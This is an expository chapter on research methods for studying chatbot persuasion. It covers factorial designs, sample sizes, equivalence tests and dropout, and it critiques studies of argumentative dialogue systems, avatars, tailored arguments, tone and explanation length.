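A factorial experiment varies two or more features independently. An experiment on free buses could combine strong or weak arguments with a plain or warm tone, and assign each participant at random to one of the four combinations. Suppose that support for free buses rises by the following number of points, after subtracting the change in a control group:

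| | Plain tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | 1 | 4 |
| Strong arguments | 6 | 7 |

Compared with weak arguments, strong ones add 5 points in a plain tone and 3 in a warm one, or 4 on average. The warm tone adds 3 points to weak arguments and 1 to strong ones, or 2 on average. This is an interaction, because the effect of tone depends on the strength of the argument. It would be concerning because people would distinguish less sharply between strong and weak arguments when the chatbot was warm. Two separate experiments, one on arguments in a plain tone and one on tone with strong arguments, would have missed the interaction.

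Wu and colleagues used a factorial design with 304 people, who each judged 24 claims before and after reading an AI's answer. The answers had low or high detail and low, medium or high confidence. Low detail meant one fact, one source and at most one statistic, while high detail meant at least two of each. Because the detailed answers contained more evidence and were generally longer, the design cannot separate the effect of the facts from that of length. That would require a third version as long as the detailed one but with no additional facts.

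This experiment had no control group, because everyone read an AI's answer to every claim. On matters of opinion, the AI supported the participant's initial view half the time and opposed it half the time, and the researchers measured movement towards the AI's side. A general drift towards the middle of the scale would count as movement towards the AI when it opposed the participant and away from the AI when it supported them, so the drift would mostly cancel out. On factual claims, the AI was always right and agreed with participants 63% of the time, so drift would cancel less fully.

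### The elaboration likelihood model

The classic factorial experiment separating the effect of arguments from that of a presentation cue is much older than today's chatbots. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded speech proposing that all students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. One version gave strong arguments, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The other gave weak ones, for instance that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions had eight arguments, the same length and the same speaker.

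The researchers also told some students that the speech was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a class at a local high school. They told each student that the university was considering the exam either for the following year, when it would affect them, or for ten years later, when it would not. The table shows each group's average attitude towards the exam, in standard units where 0 is the overall average.

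| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam would affect the students, strong arguments raised their support by 1.1 units on average and the expert source raised it by 0.1. When the exam would not affect them, strong arguments raised it by 0.3 and the expert source by 0.7.

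Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model explains this pattern. According to the model, people who are willing and able to think about an issue judge a message mainly by its arguments (the "central route" to persuasion). Otherwise they rely on cues such as the source's expertise (the "peripheral route"). A chatbot's tone may therefore have a larger effect in a study on a topic participants don't care about than it would on a question that matters to them.

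"Elaboration" in this model is a person's thinking about a message, while elaborateness is how much a system says. A user can think hard about a one-line answer or skim a page-long one. Length can even act as a cue. Petty and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier experiment by Chaiken, which gave people either two or six arguments. People who ignored the arguments could still have noticed that there were many of them, so the Missouri speeches always had eight arguments.

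The experiment separates arguments from presentation less cleanly than its design suggests. The researchers classed arguments as strong if the arguments had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, so "strong" means convincing to students who think about them, not necessarily logically sound. The strong arguments relied on statistics and the weak ones on anecdotes and opinions, so style varied with strength. Students also rated the speaker as better qualified after strong arguments (7.6 out of 11) than after weak ones (4.9). The stated source made less difference (6.8 for the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 for the school class).

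Another 18 students gave their opinion without hearing a speech, and averaged −0.18. The researchers recruited them about two years later, after the journal's reviewers asked for a comparison, so they were not a true control group. Still, only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam the following year were significantly more favourable than these students. Some of the gap between strong and weak arguments may be because weak arguments put people off.

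### Counting features in transcripts

Researchers can also record conversations, count features such as arguments or compliments, and compare the counts with changes in opinion. This takes little effort and works on past conversations. The Google DeepMind researchers used a language model to label manipulative cues in their chatbot's replies on public policy. Participants whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt tended to change their minds less, while those whose chatbot disparaged other groups tended to change them more.

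The researchers assigned the chatbot's instructions at random, but not the cues in each conversation, so the results don't establish that appeals to fear backfire. A chatbot may appeal to fear when a user is already resisting, and the resistance would then explain both the appeal and the small change of opinion.

Conversation length creates a similar problem. A user who is interested in free buses asks more questions, and so receives more arguments, more words and more friendly remarks. All three may then correlate with opinion change even if only one of them affects it. Comparing only conversations of equal length does not solve this, because something about the user or the topic still caused one conversation to contain more arguments than another.

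Researchers get better evidence when they relate the counts to features they randomised. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, by comparing averages across eight randomly assigned sets of instructions. Differences between users cannot explain a pattern across these averages, but instructions that add claims may also change the tone or the choice of arguments.

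Researchers use mediation analysis to try to divide an effect into steps. Suppose a warm tone raises trust in a chatbot by 10 points, and each additional point of trust is associated with 0.2 points more support for free buses. Researchers would multiply the two numbers and attribute 2 points of opinion change to trust. If they assigned the tone at random, the first number is a causal effect, but the second is still a correlation, since being persuaded by a chatbot may make people trust it more. To test the second step, researchers would have to change trust independently of tone, for example by telling randomly chosen users that the chatbot had made mistakes.

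Costello, Rabb and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether losing belief in a theory about Kirk's death also weakened other conspiracy beliefs a month later. They estimated an effect of 1.2 points through this route, but call the evidence only suggestive. Something other than the chatbot could have influenced both a participant's belief right after the conversation and their answers a month later.

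### How many people a study needs

Even a well-designed experiment can miss an effect if too few people take part. For a comparison of two equal groups, *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives this approximate formula:

*n* per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the difference the researchers want to detect, and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The value 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is *δ*. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the formula gives these numbers:

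| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 3,530 |
| 2 points | about 880 |
| 3 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 140 |
| 8.4 points | 50 |

Halving the difference a study needs to detect quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. Fifty people per group would be just about enough to detect the effect of a whole conversation like these, but a change of tone within it would probably have a much smaller effect.

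A study needs fewer people if it adjusts for their first ratings. In *Just the Facts*, the final ratings of people who had the standard conversation had a standard deviation of 24.6 points. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first ratings reduces a standard deviation of 25 points to 15. Without that adjustment, detecting a difference of 3 points would take almost three times as many people.

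Detecting an interaction takes an even larger sample. In the experiment on free buses, 196 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect a 3-point average effect of tone, because the two warm groups together have 392 people. Detecting a 3-point difference between the effect of tone on weak arguments and its effect on strong ones would take 784 people in each group, or more than 3,100 in all. The Missouri experiment had about 18 students in each of its eight groups, and its interaction between the source and personal relevance barely reached significance.

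Small studies can also overestimate effects. With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 15, an observed difference must be at least 5.9 points to be significant. If a warm tone really adds 2 points, about one such study in ten will find a significant effect, and nearly all of those will report an effect about three times the true size or larger. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will mainly see these overestimates.

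### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result does not prove that style has no effect. A study with 50 people per group, for example, will usually miss a true effect of 3 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test checks whether the difference is too small to matter. Researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about, say 3 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of +3 or more and the other to rule out −3 or less. If both succeed, they can treat the two styles as practically equivalent. They can also conclude this if the 90% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, lies entirely between −3 and +3.

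Suppose three studies of different sizes all find that a warm tone adds 1 point, again with a standard deviation of 15:

| People per group | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3.9 to 5.9 | −4.9 to 6.9 | Undetermined |
| 1,000 | −0.1 to 2.1 | −0.3 to 2.3 | Equivalent, and not significantly different from zero |
| 5,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Equivalent, but significantly different from zero |

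The first two studies would both report "no significant difference", but only the one with 1,000 people per group gives reason to think the effect is small. The largest study finds a real effect that is still below the chosen limit. In a fourth possible outcome, the effect differs significantly from zero and may be large enough to matter.

The conclusion depends on the limit, which statistics cannot supply. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where 9 points on a 100-point pain scale is the change at which patients with back pain begin to feel slightly better. Opinions on free buses have no such threshold. A shift of 1 point may be trivial for one user, yet matter if a chatbot pushes millions of voters in the same direction. With a standard deviation of 15, showing that an effect is smaller than 1 point takes about 3,850 people per group. Lakens suggests that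 researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. In a small study that limit is wide, so a result may count as "equivalent" even when the effect is large enough to matter.

*Just the Facts* was a fairly large experiment, with 127 to 164 people in most groups and 333 in the comparison group. Six variations that left the chatbot free to use facts showed no clear difference from the standard conversation. The data were about four to nine times as likely if there was no difference as under the alternative the researchers specified. But each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 to 7 points, more than half the effect of the whole conversation. The experiment gives good evidence that most of the effect remains after these changes, but it could easily have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points.

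### Guessing the purpose and dropping out

Participants who guess what a study is about may give the answer they think the researchers want. Petty and colleagues hid their purpose by telling students they were rating speeches for a campus radio station. The purpose is harder to hide when people rate an opinion, hear arguments about it and immediately rate it again. Wu and colleagues even marked each participant's first answer on the scale while they gave the second, which makes any change deliberate.

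Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether participants were just trying to please the researchers by telling some of them beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. If participants had mainly wanted to please, the warning should have increased the effect. But it could also have made other participants more resistant, and the two reactions may have offset each other. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite earlier research which found that such compliance is not a meaningful problem in anonymous online experiments. It is also less of a threat when researchers compare two styles of the same chatbot, because both groups can guess equally well which way they are expected to move.

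Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if more people drop out of one than another. Suppose ten people in a hundred would never change their mind about buses and the other ninety would each move by 5 points. The average effect is 4.5 points, but if the ten find the chatbot annoying and quit, the average among those who remain is 5. This is a particular risk in studies of elaborateness, because long answers may drive away the people who are least interested in the topic.

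In the experiment after the attempt on Trump's life, 32 people left the conversation about conspiracy theories early, compared with three in the unrelated chat and none who read the fact list. The first group was only about twice as large as each of the others, so its size explains only a small part of the difference. The researchers kept the people who left in the analysis and assumed that their opinions had not changed. This assumption is cautious, but it would still overstate the effect if the chatbot had pushed some of them in the opposite direction.

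The researchers also calculated Lee bounds, which make the groups comparable by removing people from the group with less dropout. Removing those with the highest ratings gives one limit for the effect, and removing those with the lowest gives the other. For participants' own theories, the chatbot's advantage over the unrelated chat remained even after allowing for sampling error, but its advantage over the fact list did not. Unequal dropout could therefore explain the advantage over the fact list in that experiment.

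## User studies of argumentative dialogue systems

Researchers who build argumentative dialogue systems usually test them on a few dozen people and mostly ask them whether the system is pleasant, clear and trustworthy. Fewer ask what users think about the topic after the conversation. The studies still help separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of their delivery, because some change only the delivery and others only the arguments.

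### Elaborateness

Elaborateness is harder to isolate because a longer turn usually contains another argument. Aicher and colleagues studied it in argumentative dialogue systems and presented their work in Copenhagen in July 2023.

A study could separate the effect of turn length from that of content by giving two groups the same ten arguments, one group in ten short turns and the other in three long ones.

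### The same arguments with a face and a voice

In *The Influence of Avatar Interfaces on Argumentative Dialogues*, Aicher, Weber and colleagues (2023) changed only how BEA delivered its arguments. They recruited 84 native English speakers from the UK, the US and Australia through a crowdsourcing site and asked them to go through at least ten arguments about marriage. For 46 of them, a full-length animated figure spoke the arguments in a synthetic voice and moved about the screen to point things out. The other 38 read the replies in a silent chat window. Both versions used the same stored arguments and the same rules for choosing among them.

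Afterwards, participants rated statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree). These are some of the average ratings:

| Statement | Avatar | Text only | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt engaged in the conversation | 3.40 | 2.83 | Yes |
| I trust the system | 3.44 | 2.97 | Yes |
| I can rely on the system | 2.96 | 2.94 | No |
| The information was true | 3.67 | 3.61 | No |
| The arguments were conclusive | 3.21 | 3.06 | No |
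| The responses were too long | 2.58 | 2.03 | Yes |

People who used the system with the avatar said they trusted it more, but they rated its information as hardly any truer. If the avatar's appeal had affected how people judged the arguments, it should have raised the ratings for truth and conclusiveness.

The last row is relevant to elaborateness because people found the replies longer when they had to listen to them, even though the replies came from the same stock of sentences. Conversations with the avatar lasted 32.5 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for text, partly because the avatar's server was slow to respond. How long an answer seems therefore depends on more than its word count, and a system that learns from complaints about length might cut arguments when the voice is the actual problem.

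None of these differences is reliable on its own. Participants answered 63 questions about the system, and 11 of the answers differed significantly between the groups, compared with about three expected by chance. Aicher and colleagues called the study exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. The strictest common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 63, which gives 0.0008, and only the complaint that the avatar reacted too slowly has a *p*-value near that. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single item, since the avatar scored better on all 12 questions about engagement.

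Two of the three significant items on trust were about automated systems in general, such as whether they usually work well. Half an hour with the avatar may have changed people's view of automation, but the avatar group may also have been more trusting from the start. The researchers can't tell which, because they asked about trust only after the conversation.

They did ask for opinions on marriage before and after. In their later overview of BEA, Aicher and colleagues report no significant difference in opinion between the groups or between the two ratings, and conclude that an avatar can raise engagement and trust without manipulating users' opinions. The samples are too small to support that conclusion. By the formula for sample size given earlier, a study with groups of 46 and 38 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. If the standard deviation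 is 15 points on a 100-point scale, that is 9 points, about as much as an entire persuasive conversation moved people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

A larger sample would not have been enough either, because this avatar argued for neither side. If it made every argument more convincing, users who had mostly asked for reasons against marriage would move further against it, and users who had mostly asked for reasons in favour would move the other way. These shifts would cancel out in the average. To detect the effect, the researchers would have to check whether people's final opinions were more closely related to the arguments they had received in the avatar group than in the text group.

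The voice and the avatar were also tested together, so their effects cannot be separated. Another evaluation of the Ulm system, with 202 participants, left out the avatar and compared speaking and listening with choosing from a menu and reading. The sample is much larger, but the comparison changes both input and output, and people may react differently to talking than to being talked to. The content may also differ between the groups. In the earlier trial with 20 people, those who spoke to BEA heard more arguments than those who used the menu. If that happened here too, a difference in opinions would not isolate the effect of speech.

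### Getting users to hear the other side

BEA can also change which arguments people hear, without changing how it delivers them, by offering an opposing argument. Aicher and colleagues tested these offers with paid crowd workers, who had to hear at least ten arguments. Thirty used a version that made the offers and 28 used one that did not. None knew that the system was scoring how far they engaged with the other side.

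BEA made 262 offers, nearly nine per person, and users accepted 201 of them (77%). Of the 30 participants who received offers, 24 heard mostly arguments against their own stance, compared with 15 of the 28 who received none. The difference is narrowly significant (*p* = 0.032), but the continuity correction often used for small tables would raise the *p*-value to 0.06. The share of opposing arguments each person heard was also higher with the offers, so they probably broadened what people heard.

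BEA is based on the idea that people seek out arguments they already agree with, yet more than half of the control participants, who chose arguments on their own, sought out ones they disagreed with. This may be because all participants were told to explore enough arguments to form a well-founded opinion. People who ask a chatbot about marriage at home have no such instructions.

The significant rise in BEA's score for "reflective engagement" is weaker evidence. BEA chooses each offer to raise that score, so it goes up whenever a user says yes. The score is based on which arguments appeared on the screen and whether the user clicked to agree, so someone who accepted every offer and skimmed the replies could score as well as someone who thought hard about each one. A separate measure, such as asking users to state the best objection to their own view, would have been more informative.

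In three cases out of four, people who had asked for one kind of argument accepted another kind when the system suggested it. BEA makes these suggestions to balance the two sides, and it asks first. A system with a different formula could use the same polite suggestions to steer everyone toward arguments for one side. The study can't show whether that would change opinions. Participants also had little reason to refuse, since they were paid and had to get through ten arguments anyway.

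*Towards breaking the self-imposed filter bubble in argumentative dialogues* tested a later, less polite strategy in a laboratory with 60 people. A self-imposed filter bubble is the narrow range of views that people end up with when they ignore information that contradicts their beliefs. The system estimates how deep in the bubble a user is from four quantities: the balance of the arguments heard, how relevant the user finds each subtopic, and the user's true and false knowledge. It compares this estimate with two averages from an earlier study, one for people who received arguments matched to their interests and one for people who received arguments at random.

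For the first five requests, the system presents the arguments the user asks for and only monitors the user. After that, if a user scores below the first benchmark and another argument would do more for balance and knowledge than the requested one, the system presents that argument instead and explains why. A user between the two benchmarks gets either the requested argument or a replacement, depending on how the last three turns went. A user above the second benchmark gets the requested argument, provided their score hasn't just fallen.

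The researchers report that the strategy succeeded in breaking users' bubbles. Here too, the system selects arguments to improve the quantities that define the bubble, so some of this success follows from the design. The system's explanation of each replacement deserves more attention than it gets, because users who know that an argument has been swapped, and why, can object or make allowance for it. Without the explanation, the swap would be hard to notice.

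Unrequested objections can annoy people, so the Ulm group and its partners asked whether an avatar's gestures might make such objections more welcome. They combined two ways of choosing arguments, one that follows the user's interests and one that tries to break the user's filter bubble, with two avatars, one that gestured and one that stood idle. To keep the gestures neutral, two experts set criteria that ruled out crossed arms, thumbs up and anything else that might show emotion. When a user asked for a new argument, the software picked one of 25 gestures at random, so no gesture was tied to one side of the debate.

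The experiment's factorial design is well suited to testing whether gestures matter more when the system presents arguments that the user did not want. But only 56 people took part, which is 14 per version if they were spread evenly over the four versions. An experiment of that size can reliably detect an interaction only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. Gestures are unlikely to have an effect anywhere near that large, so the experiment can't settle the question.

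All these systems avoid open disagreement. BEA's designers expect people who meet an opponent to defend their view instead of examining it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) tested open disagreement in a study of 83 people, whose chatbot always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave both sides.

| Chatbot | People | Changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
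| Always disagreed | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Always agreed | 27 | 9 (33%) |
| Gave both sides | 29 | 9 (31%) |

Constant disagreement did not make most people cling to their opinions, but it is harder to tell how many the chatbot convinced. A third of the people whose chatbot agreed with them also changed their opinion, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two statements of the same view. The researchers looked for changes in the conversation logs, where a participant may concede a point to a chatbot that keeps disagreeing without believing it. The percentages also don't show how much people's opinions changed.

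This experiment mainly concerns content, because a chatbot that always disagrees presents different arguments from one that always agrees. The disagreeing chatbot's result differed significantly from the balanced one's but not from the agreeing one's. That contrast is not meaningful, because the balanced and agreeing chatbots had almost the same result, and one comparison fell just below the significance threshold while the other fell just above it.

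### Arguments chosen for a person's beliefs and concerns

The same mistake is easy to make with a better-known experiment on tailored arguments by Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, who built the persuasive system that models a user's beliefs and concerns. Belief means how far the user accepts an argument and the possible replies to it. Concerns are the things that matter to the user, such as money or fairness, and a user may believe an argument that touches none of them.

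The system uses these models to plan ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each turn, it simulates how the rest of the conversation might go after each argument it could present, using its model of the user to predict the replies. It scores the outcome of each simulation, runs more simulations for the arguments that look promising, and then presents the one that has done best. This lets it choose an argument in real time, even though the graph contains far too many possible conversations to check them all.

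The researchers compared this system with a baseline that ignored beliefs and concerns. People who talked to the tailored system changed their opinion significantly, while those who talked to the baseline did not. The researchers concluded that the tailored system was better, but the results do not support this because the average changes in the two groups were close.

To see why, suppose the tailored system moves people's opinions by 2.2 points on average and the baseline moves them by 1.8, each with a standard error of 1 point (the typical gap between an average from a sample this size and the true value). An average is statistically significant at the usual level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

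| | Average change | Standard error | Change / standard error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored system | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Baseline | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Difference between them | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.78 |

The first two rows are each a test of whether one system changed opinions. Only the third is a test of whether one system did better than the other, and it provides almost no evidence of that. The difference is small, and its standard error is larger than the other two because it includes the uncertainty of both averages. Even if tailoring had no effect, two systems like these would often fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold by chance.

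The experiment doesn't show that tailoring fails, either, since a comparison like this could easily miss a modest benefit.

A clear advantage for the tailored system would also be ambiguous. The system changes which content a user receives but not its wording, so a user who cares about money hears more about money. This could persuade users legitimately, by addressing their concerns. It could also persuade them by leaving out everything else, including points that might put them off. The baseline neither targets users' concerns nor avoids off-putting points, so comparing the two systems would not show how much each contributed.

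### Opening minds instead of changing them

Most of these experiments measure success by whether participants move towards a position. *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) instead measured whether people became more accepting of those who disagree with them, so a participant could count as a success without changing their opinion.

The researchers collected 183 dialogues using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the chatbot. The trained "wizards" drew on a store of arguments to choose what to say next. Before and after the dialogue, participants rated whether people with the opposing view had good reasons for it, how moral they were, and how intellectually capable they were. Ratings of their reasons improved more than ratings of their morals and intellect.

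This pattern is what one would expect if the arguments themselves changed the ratings. A dialogue that explains why people hold a view gives a participant direct evidence about their reasons, but only indirect evidence about their character. If participants had just been responding to a pleasant chat, all three ratings should have risen. The pattern is only suggestive, since participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for, most obviously on the question about reasons. The researchers also measured the ratings again straight after the dialogue, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

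They then tested two real chatbots, one that drew on Wikipedia and one that drew on arguments and was further trained on the wizards' dialogues. The argument-based chatbot picked its arguments with a standard keyword-matching formula, a cruder method than a wizard's judgement. The two chatbots did about equally well at opening minds, but people found the argument-based one clearer and more engaging.

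So people can prefer one chatbot without being influenced more by it, as far as a study of this kind can tell. The avatar study also hints at this, with higher ratings for engagement but no visible shift in opinion. This is a reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of influence, since users may like a chatbot that doesn't sway them or be swayed by one they find dull.

### What a test for manipulation would need

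To detect manipulation, a study would have to show that one version of a system leads people to accept bad arguments they would otherwise reject. A change of opinion alone does not show this. Aicher and colleagues chose the debate on marriage partly because its arguments were balanced and of high quality. That choice suits a system meant to inform people, but it left the study with no bad arguments for testing whether the avatar made users less critical.

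Aicher and colleagues chose marriage over more urgent questions because strong feelings might have masked the effect of the avatar. It is unclear whether this makes the effect look larger or smaller than it would on other topics. The Missouri experiment on exams suggests that delivery has more influence when the topic is mild. But people form opinions on immigration or abortion with a good deal of emotion, and results from an avatar that stays neutral about marriage tell us little about how a warm voice that takes a side would affect those opinions.

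The systems also limit what users can do. BEA's users can ask questions, agree and disagree, but they cannot put forward their own arguments. Its designers chose this limit to keep the conversation from turning into a debate. When people talk to ChatGPT or Claude, they bring up their own reasons and the chatbot replies to them, so it has many more chances to flatter, concede or change the subject.

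The most basic limit of these studies is their number of participants. The table shows the smallest difference between two groups that each study could reliably detect, in standard deviations and in points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 15. The figures for the studies of speech and gestures are based on the assumption that the groups were equal in size.

| Comparison | People | Standard deviations | Points |
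|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or menu | 202 | 0.39 | 6 |
| Avatar or text | 84 | 0.61 | 9 |
| With or without offers of opposing arguments | 58 | 0.74 | 11 |
| Gestures or none | 56 | 0.75 | 11 |

Even after adjusting for people's first ratings, with the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, the avatar study could reliably detect only differences of at least 5 to 6 points. That is still a large effect to expect from a change of delivery alone.

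BEA could still be used for a proper test. Researchers could add weak arguments to its collection, after checking that careful readers reject them. The avatar would then present strong arguments to some users and weak ones to others, while further groups read the same arguments as text. If the difference in persuasive effect between strong and weak arguments were smaller with the avatar than with text, the avatar would be impairing people's judgement, regardless of how their average opinion of marriage changed. But detecting a 3-point change in that difference would require about 3,100 people, as calculated earlier, roughly 37 times the number in the avatar study.

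## Experiments that change length, tone or style

The effects of length, tone and style are easier to study in general-purpose language models than in systems like BEA, because researchers can change how a chatbot writes with a few lines of instructions. But the same instructions may also change the reasons the chatbot gives.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations make an AI's answers more believable, using exam and trivia questions with known answers. Participants saw a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

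In the experiment on style, 179 people judged 40 answers each. The answers came in nine versions, combining three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions, at about nine words, contained only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

People found an answer more believable with a long explanation than with a short one, and least believable with none. This seems unjustified, because longer explanations did not appear to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were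 about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

Suppose someone who sees answers without explanations gives the right ones a 65% chance of being correct and the wrong ones a 60% chance. If long explanations raise both figures by 10 points, this person accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, but is no better at telling them apart.

The explanations in this experiment differed in content as well as in length and confidence. The model's answer was the same in all nine versions, but long explanations included reasons that short ones left out, and some reasons differed between versions. For example, one question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they have the same velocity afterwards. The confident long version explained that the carts move on together, while the unsure short version said that their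 velocities might differ before and after the collision. The experiment therefore can't show whether people responded to the number of reasons or just to the number of words.

It does show that the additional reasons did not help these readers check the answer, probably because few of them knew the subjects. A physicist might have gained more from a long explanation about colliding carts. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after reading the AI's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

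Confidence in a factual answer differs from an opinion on a disputed question. But because the questions had known answers, the researchers could see that people became more confident without knowing more. If a long reply about free buses made people surer of their view, it would be harder to tell whether the added certainty was justified.

Longer messages also tend to persuade other language models, which are cheaper to test than human readers, but the result does not carry over to people. A model may have learned to favour long answers from preference training. It also processes every word without effort, while a person may skim or stop reading. And it lacks the opinions that people form over years and may be reluctant to abandon.

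### When a confident tone is informative

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, stated confidence also had a large effect on participants' ratings, which were lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". Different participants saw the same answer with different phrases, so the phrase did not indicate whether the answer was right.

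The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose tone reflected its confidence. They took the probability the model assigned to each answer and kept only the judgements for which the phrase matched it. For instance, they kept "I am not sure" only when the probability was low. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, people did not choose more correct answers themselves.

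Whether a word is presentation or content can therefore depend on the chatbot. "Undoubtedly" is only a matter of tone if a chatbot writes it because it is set to sound assured, but the word is evidence that the answer is right if the chatbot uses it only where it is rarely wrong.

### Switching sides and shifting in strength

Wu and colleagues, who varied the detail and confidence of an AI's answers, distinguish two ways in which a belief can change. A "belief switch" is a move from one side of the scale to the other. "Belief shift" measures how far a person moves towards the AI's side:

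belief shift = *a* · (*x*after − *x*before)

Here *x* is the person's belief on a scale from −50 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 50 (certainly true, or complete agreement), and *a* is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. When the AI opposes a claim, a person who moves from 30 to 10 has a shift of 20 without switching sides, while a person who moves from 5 to −5 switches sides with a shift of 10.

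In 21% of the trials, people switched to the AI's side. In another 38%, they moved towards the AI without switching, by becoming either surer of a view the AI shared or less sure of one it opposed. A study that recorded only which side people were on would have missed the changes in that 38%. In 19% of trials, people moved away from the AI.

Detailed answers led to more switches and larger shifts than sparse ones. The paper gives an average shift of 11.6 points for both, which must be a misprint. The averages for the three tones imply an overall average of about 13.1 points, so if sparse answers moved people by 11.6, detailed answers moved them by about 14.7. This 3-point difference reflects the extra evidence in the detailed answers at least as much as their length.

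The effect of tone is easier to interpret, because the facts stayed the same.

| Tone | Average shift towards the AI | Trials in which people moved away from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Assertive | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

The last figure comes from the paper's table of counts, since its text gives 45.1%, which the counts rule out.

Hedging made the AI less persuasive and sometimes backfired. One hedged answer about the 2016 Olympics was "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro", with an encyclopedia named as the source. The AI was always right about facts in this study, so hedges like this made people less likely to accept correct information. Misreadings don't explain why hedged answers did worse, because participants misread the AI's position about as often with the other two tones. This happened in about 10% of trials, and those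 participants usually moved away from the AI's actual position.

The researchers also suggest that overconfidence discourages people from switching sides. Neutral answers produced significantly more switches than hedged ones, while assertive answers did not. But both comparisons are with hedged answers, so they don't test whether assertive answers produced fewer switches than neutral ones. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg's study of tailored arguments had the same problem.

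Detail and tone had more effect on people whose initial opinion was weak. Someone who has never thought about bus fares is therefore more easily swayed by how a chatbot writes than someone who has argued about them for years.

### Warmth and familiar examples

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, wrote the arguments in advance to keep them the same across live conversations. Their 407 participants in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts have assessed the project's risks and recommend setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then asked an AI assistant about the project and answered both questions again.

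The assistant always argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and it used the same counterarguments with everyone. Every reply had the same format: a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing sentence inviting the participant to reconsider the budget. A warm version also praised the participant's questions and used emojis. A tailored version said it would base its explanations on the participant's work, studies or hobbies, then used analogies and terms from that field. The researchers call this tailoring "contextualization". Each participant's assistant was warm, tailored, both or neither.

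The plain assistant persuaded people most. The table shows how many points more or less each version moved people away from the experts than the plain one did.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation | 0 | about −7 |
| Explanation tailored to the user | about −7 | about −4 (not significant) |

Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. One possible explanation is that references to a person's hobbies suit a friendly assistant but seem odd from a formal one. Yazan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

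Although the arguments were the same, tailored replies were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and tailoring made the text easier to read. When the researchers added length and readability to their statistical model, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant. Length and readability may have been the real causes, but the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot show this.

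Suppose a chatbot adds a sentence about shops whenever it discusses free buses with a shopkeeper. If shopkeepers find these replies less convincing, the cause could be either the mention of shops or the extra length. A statistical model can separate the two only if some replies mention shops without being longer, or are longer without mentioning shops. There are few such replies when the tailoring adds the words. The researchers could have avoided this problem by adding 21 neutral words to the general replies, but they would then have been comparing tailored replies with padded ones.

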